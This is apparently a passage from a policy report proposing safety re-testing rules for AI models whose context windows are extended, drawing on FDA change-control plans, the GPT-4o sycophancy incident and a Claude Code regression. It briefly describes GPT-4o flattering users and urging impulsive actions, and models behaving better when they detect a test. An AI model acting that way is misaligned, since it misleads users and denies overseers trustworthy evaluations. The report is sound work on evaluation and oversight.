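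Another weakness of voluntary rules is that companies can rewrite them quickly. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 of its policy in less than five months, and its policy page still listed 3.4 as the current version on 2 December 2026. Anthropic publishes each version with a record of the changes, which is good practice, but customers can't assume that a trigger in force when they bought a model will still apply when its context window grows.

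### Who checks that the tested version is the one on sale

Outside reviews could catch differences between the product a company tested and the one it sells, but most have a different purpose. METR and GovAI compare or assess policies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades whole companies in areas such as risk assessment, mainly from public documents and a survey. These grades are too coarse to show that one model's context window grew after its tests.

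Anthropic plans to commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year. The reviewers will check whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, "not substantive outcomes". They could find that a Risk Report was late, but they would pass one that came out on time even if it relied on tests at 200,000 tokens. Reviews of the Risk Reports cover more, including whether the evidence is sufficient and the reasoning sound. Anthropic must complete such a review only when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

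Outside testers often get only a short time with an early version of the model before release, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Opus 4.6. Their results may not apply to the final model, let alone to a longer context window added months later.

The EU code addresses this problem more directly. A Model Report must describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ. Testers must run the model the way people are expected to use it, including the software and tools around it. The company must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show whether the typical input had 500 tokens or 500,000, but they can't rule out a few much longer ones. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never see the samples.

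After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. An outside team could use this access to test the model at a range of input lengths across the context window that customers have. But a company need not offer access to a model that it classifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, and it might classify a model this way if the only change is a longer window.

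## What a re-testing rule for longer context would contain

Company policies and laws mostly leave it unclear whether a longer context window requires new safety tests. Makers of regulated products settle such questions through change management, deciding in advance which changes need which tests and who must approve them. Staff can then look up a change's category instead of arguing about whether it is "significant".

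### How the FDA handles changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a well-developed system of this kind for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan in an application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

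1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks set in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA wants only a limited number of changes in each plan, each linked to a particular test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its software on new data or support another make of scanner, but it can't use a plan to change what the device is for. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer will probably need a new application, and the FDA can take legal action if the manufacturer makes the change without one.

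*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out, in patients whose data had not been used to train it. The developers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. An AI developer could likewise require a model with a longer context window to meet the original safety targets and do no worse than the version already on sale.

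Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. The researchers suspect there are unidentified barriers to their use.

### Where the comparison fails

The FDA can refuse to authorise a plan, but general-purpose chatbots don't need approval from a US or EU regulator before they go on sale. Only the developer would enforce its plan, unless a law or contract backed it up.

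A medical device also has a defined purpose, and the plan has to stay within it. Companies advertise longer context windows for new uses, such as reading a whole code base. By the FDA's logic, some context extensions would be too large a change for a plan and need a new application.

Testers can compare a diagnosis with what the patient turned out to have, but a conversation rarely has one correct answer. The FDA is still deciding how to handle this. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change its policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is concerned about open-ended inputs, variable outputs, and devices that change when another company updates the underlying model. The agency also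 asks about conversational tools that start with general information and become more directive over many turns, a risk that grows as conversations get longer.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA does not explain how a manufacturer should set the design requirements that would determine the pass marks. She also points out that existing rules require new tests after a design change, but generative AI can drift without a design change. A context extension avoids the second problem because it requires someone to decide, on a specific date, to raise the limit.

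### Two cases in which the usual tests missed a problem

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model kept its name, but OpenAI had trained it further, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It became more sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

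OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. It did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

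OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a score. It also said it would announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", which would make a new default context length a launch too.

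The GPT-4o update involved a retrained model. In spring 2026, however, Claude Code got worse for many users even though the model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Anthropic attributes the decline to three changes to the product around the model in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect | Result |
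|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent to users |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the removal on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its choices |
| System prompt limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

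Long context windows contributed to the second fault. According to InfoQ, Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, explained that in an extreme case a user might leave a session with 900,000 tokens in its context for more than an hour. The system would then have to process all of them again, which would use up much of the user's allowance. Anthropic tried to reduce this usage by removing old reasoning, and that change introduced the bug. A 200,000-token window could not have held such a session.

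The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug, and some staff were using a different version from the public one. Anthropic also tested the limits on reply length for several weeks without finding a problem. It found the 3% drop when it used a broader set of tests, so more weeks of the same tests would probably not have helped.

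Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might make Claude less intelligent, it will add a waiting period, more tests and a gradual release. These are checks on quality, but a company could use the same procedure for a new context limit and add safety tests.

### The trigger

Several published proposals contain parts of a re-testing rule, but they cover AI systems and their updates in general. The combination below, including its thresholds and choice of tests, is therefore new and not an established standard.

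The rule should state specifically what triggers re-testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company zero for how often it evaluates its models, because the company promises to test again before "any major updates" without giving details. The assessment recommends a fixed interval combined with a measure of training computation. A trigger based on computation would miss most context extensions, so the rule also needs a threshold for context length in tokens.

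A rule that required re-testing whenever the maximum or default context length grew by half would have covered both the fivefold extension of Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's new default for GPT-6.1 Sol. A rule triggered by a doubling would not have covered the OpenAI change, which was a 1.84-fold increase, from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens. The company should measure the increase from the length it last tested, so that it can't avoid re-testing by extending the context in small steps.

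| Change since the last tests | Tests before release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum or default rises by less than half | Short inputs on the new setup | Product manager |
| Maximum or default rises by half or more, with the same weights | Short inputs, length sweep, guard models, long agent runs | Head of safety |
| Further training or rescaling for longer inputs | All of these, plus dangerous-capability tests | Head of safety, after a second review |
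| New compaction threshold or summary prompt | Survival of users' instructions, long agent runs | Head of safety |

A company could do most of this work early by testing a new model at the longest context length it might sell. A later increase up to that length would then need only the short-input check and a few long requests on the new servers. The rule would reward early testing, much as the FDA's plans do.

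### The tests

The length sweep uses the same harmful and harmless requests at every length. The surrounding text should include natural documents and conversations, some related to the request, because related text can weaken refusals more than random padding does. Testers also need to check that the model can still do harmless tasks at each length, or they may mistake an inability to do the task for a refusal.

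A re-testing rule would need more than one score for each context length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model's retrieval stayed perfect up to 28,000 tokens, but its success at tracking six dependent steps had fallen to about 30% by 16,000. It recommends a separate measure and threshold for each kind of task. Refusing a harmful request, resisting a planted instruction and remembering a user's restriction are also different tasks, and a model may lose one of these abilities at a much shorter length than the others.

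Short inputs need their own test because extending the window can affect them too, as happened in Anthropic's 2025 routing error. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a method well suited to this. Before training, the developer declares which inputs an update is meant to affect. Afterwards, testers run the old and new versions on other inputs and count every changed decision as "leakage". A company extending a window from 200,000 tokens to a million could declare that the update should affect only inputs longer than 200,000 tokens, then check shorter inputs for leakage.

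In experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters, leakage was common. After training on one subject or policy, only 7 to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. Much of this did not show up in averages. One medical update raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points, while 7.7% of the answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong. These updates changed the weights, so raising the context limit on an unchanged model should cause far less leakage, and the same test would check whether it does.

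*RADE* (2026) puts the idea into a simple formula for an AI system whose outcomes fall into a few types, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* of the system chooses for request *x*, so *D* is the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. If a longer window makes a model wrongly answer ten requests out of 1,000 and correctly refuse ten others that it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same but *D* is 2%. A change may be an improvement, so testers have to look at the requests whose outcomes changed. *RADE* recommends both a permanent set of requests, which makes versions comparable, and a fresh set, which the developer can't have tuned the system to pass.

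A company needs to test its guard models at the same lengths as the main model, because many guard models miss unsafe passages in inputs that would fill only a few percent of a large context window. Chen and colleagues also tested guard models on long replies and many-shot jailbreaks, and a company should include both in its tests if its product makes them possible.

For the agent runs, testers would give the agent a restriction at the start, let it do hours of legitimate work, and then create an opportunity to break the restriction. They would use the product's own compaction settings and repeat some runs without compaction to learn whether the agent loses the restriction in a summary or ignores it in a very full window.

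### Pass marks, approval and publication

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a way for a model's business customers to control updates. The customer writes down how the model must behave, tests each type of risk separately, and holds back the update for review if the model fails on any of them. In the paper's example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, and no code may fail a security check. A developer could do the same before extending a context window.

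Setting the pass mark before testing matters because a company that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result. For the sweep, a reasonable mark might be that the refusal rate for harmful requests at every length stays within two percentage points of the rate at 8,000 tokens. The tests have to be large enough to rule out a bigger fall, or a company could pass by running too few requests to detect one.

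The approver should be a named person who is not responsible for meeting the launch date. In OpenAI's case, the test results conflicted with the expert testers' judgment, and somebody had to decide which to believe. A pass mark can't settle every such case, so the approver also needs the power to stop the launch of a model that has passed, and should record the reasons for overriding either kind of evidence.

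The company would then add a dated entry to the system card. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling describe each change made under a plan, how the manufacturer tested it and how users will learn of it. For a context window, the entry would give the old and new limits, the longest input in each safety test, the results by length, and whether the weights had changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that changes such as retraining or new tools can invalidate earlier evidence, so developers must track which version each result supports. The dated entry would let customers check this quickly.

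### What a length sweep would cost

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests at 8,000 tokens, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 97% at a longer length. That is a tripling of failures, from 1% to 3%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The usual formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of requests needed at each length:

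*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765.

With 765 requests, the developer would expect about eight failures if the model refuses 99% of them and 23 if it refuses 97%. The table uses an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens.

| Input length in tokens | Total input for 765 requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6 million | $31 |
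| 32,000 | 24 million | $122 |
| 128,000 | 98 million | $490 |
| 512,000 | 392 million | $1,958 |
| 1,000,000 | 765 million | $3,825 |
| All five | 1.29 billion | $6,426 |

The same sweep would cost about $360 at the launch prices of Meta's Muse Ember, and would have cost about $7,300 at what Anthropic charged for Sonnet 4 in August 2025. A developer running its own model would presumably pay less, because it pays for the computation rather than the retail price.

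The sample size is also approximate. Comparing each of four longer lengths with the 8,000-token result could push the chance of at least one false alarm close to 20%. Correcting for this would take about 1,090 requests per length and raise the total cost to about $9,100 at $5 per million tokens. But using the same requests at every length can make the comparison more precise. If every request that failed at 8,000 tokens also failed at the longer length, about 400 requests would be enough.

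The sweep so far covers only harmful requests, with one kind of surrounding text and one run. Adding an equal number of harmless requests doubles the cost. Three kinds of surrounding text and three runs of each test multiply it by nine more, so the total at $5 per million is

$6,426 × 2 × 3 × 3 ≈ $116,000.

That version produces almost 69,000 replies. A model can grade most of them cheaply, but having people check one in 20, at two minutes each, would take about 115 hours. Experts would also have to write or find realistic long inputs, and that work may well cost more than the computation.

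Long agent runs are expensive because the agent resends its whole context to the model at every step. If the context grows steadily to 800,000 tokens over 200 steps, it averages 400,000 tokens a step, or 80 million in total. At the assumed price, one run costs $400 and 100 runs cost $40,000. Discounts for recently processed text would reduce this a good deal. Chishti and colleagues list the cost of continuous testing among the open problems and suggest tests that adapt to the risk. A company could, for example, start with a small sweep at the longest length and run the full version only if something looked wrong.

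### Delay

The automated part of the sweep doesn't have to delay a launch for long. If the developer ran ten million-token requests at once and each took two minutes, 765 requests would take about two and a half hours. Human review and agent runs might take days or weeks. But a company usually knows well ahead that it will extend a context window, and Anthropic had nearly three months between releasing Sonnet 4 and extending its window.

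Most product changes would not trigger the rule at all, and a small increase in length needs only a short test.

### Incomparable tests

Companies would choose different requests, surrounding text and graders, so a 98% refusal rate at one company might not mean the same thing as 98% at another. The rule is meant for comparing the same model at two context lengths, or a developer's old setup with its new one. The developer can keep everything else fixed in these comparisons, so outsiders can still learn whether its model gets worse with length.

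Random variation is harder to deal with. Chishti and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same programming task on two days, and its code passed every test on the first day but failed a security check on the second. They suspected a hidden change at Anthropic but also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could also explain the failure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with AI graders, which make mistakes too, and measures how much of an apparent change is noise.

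A re-testing rule would require labs to run the unchanged model twice and measure how much its results differ before they attribute a change to the longer window. In ordinary chat, Usama and Qadir found that merely processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21% of an unchanged model's replies. None of the updates they tested could meet their standard on open-ended chat. Re-tests should therefore concentrate on outcomes that a grader can classify clearly, such as whether the model refused, followed a planted instruction or deleted a file.

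### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it detects a test, and a harmful question that follows 900,000 tokens of encyclopaedia articles looks very much like a test. Comparing results across context lengths corrects for this only if the model is equally likely to detect the test at every length. If longer padding looks more artificial, the model could become more careful as the input grows, and the comparison would hide a real decline in safety.

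More realistic inputs would help. Arnold & Porter explain that one method the FDA is considering is "shadow deployment", in which a device works on live cases without affecting patients' care. An AI company could do something similar with long agent sessions that users had agreed to share. Many sessions outgrow the old window, and the software compacts them. If the company had kept the full record, it could replay the session without compaction in the longer window, using simulated tools so that no real files were at risk, and see what the model would have done next. This would also produce natural inputs longer than the old limit.

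### Staged release as a substitute

A company might prefer to release the longer window to a few customers and watch what happens. The FDA is similarly asking whether it could accept more uncertainty about medical devices before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

Small trials can miss problems because users may not complain about a model that agrees with them or helps them do something harmful. Trial users liked OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which made the company more confident in a bad release.

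Small trials also contain few very long sessions. Suppose one session in 1,000 exceeds 500,000 tokens. A trial with 100,000 sessions would then include about 100 of them, and a failure that affected 1% of those would have about a 37% chance of never appearing. The sweep, by contrast, has 765 requests at each length, all chosen because they are dangerous.

After the sweep, a company could still release the longer context window in stages and state the conditions for returning to the old limit. Reversing a change can be slow, though. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o three days after it finished rolling out an update, but Anthropic took 34 days to restore Claude Code's default reasoning effort, even though users began complaining soon after the change.
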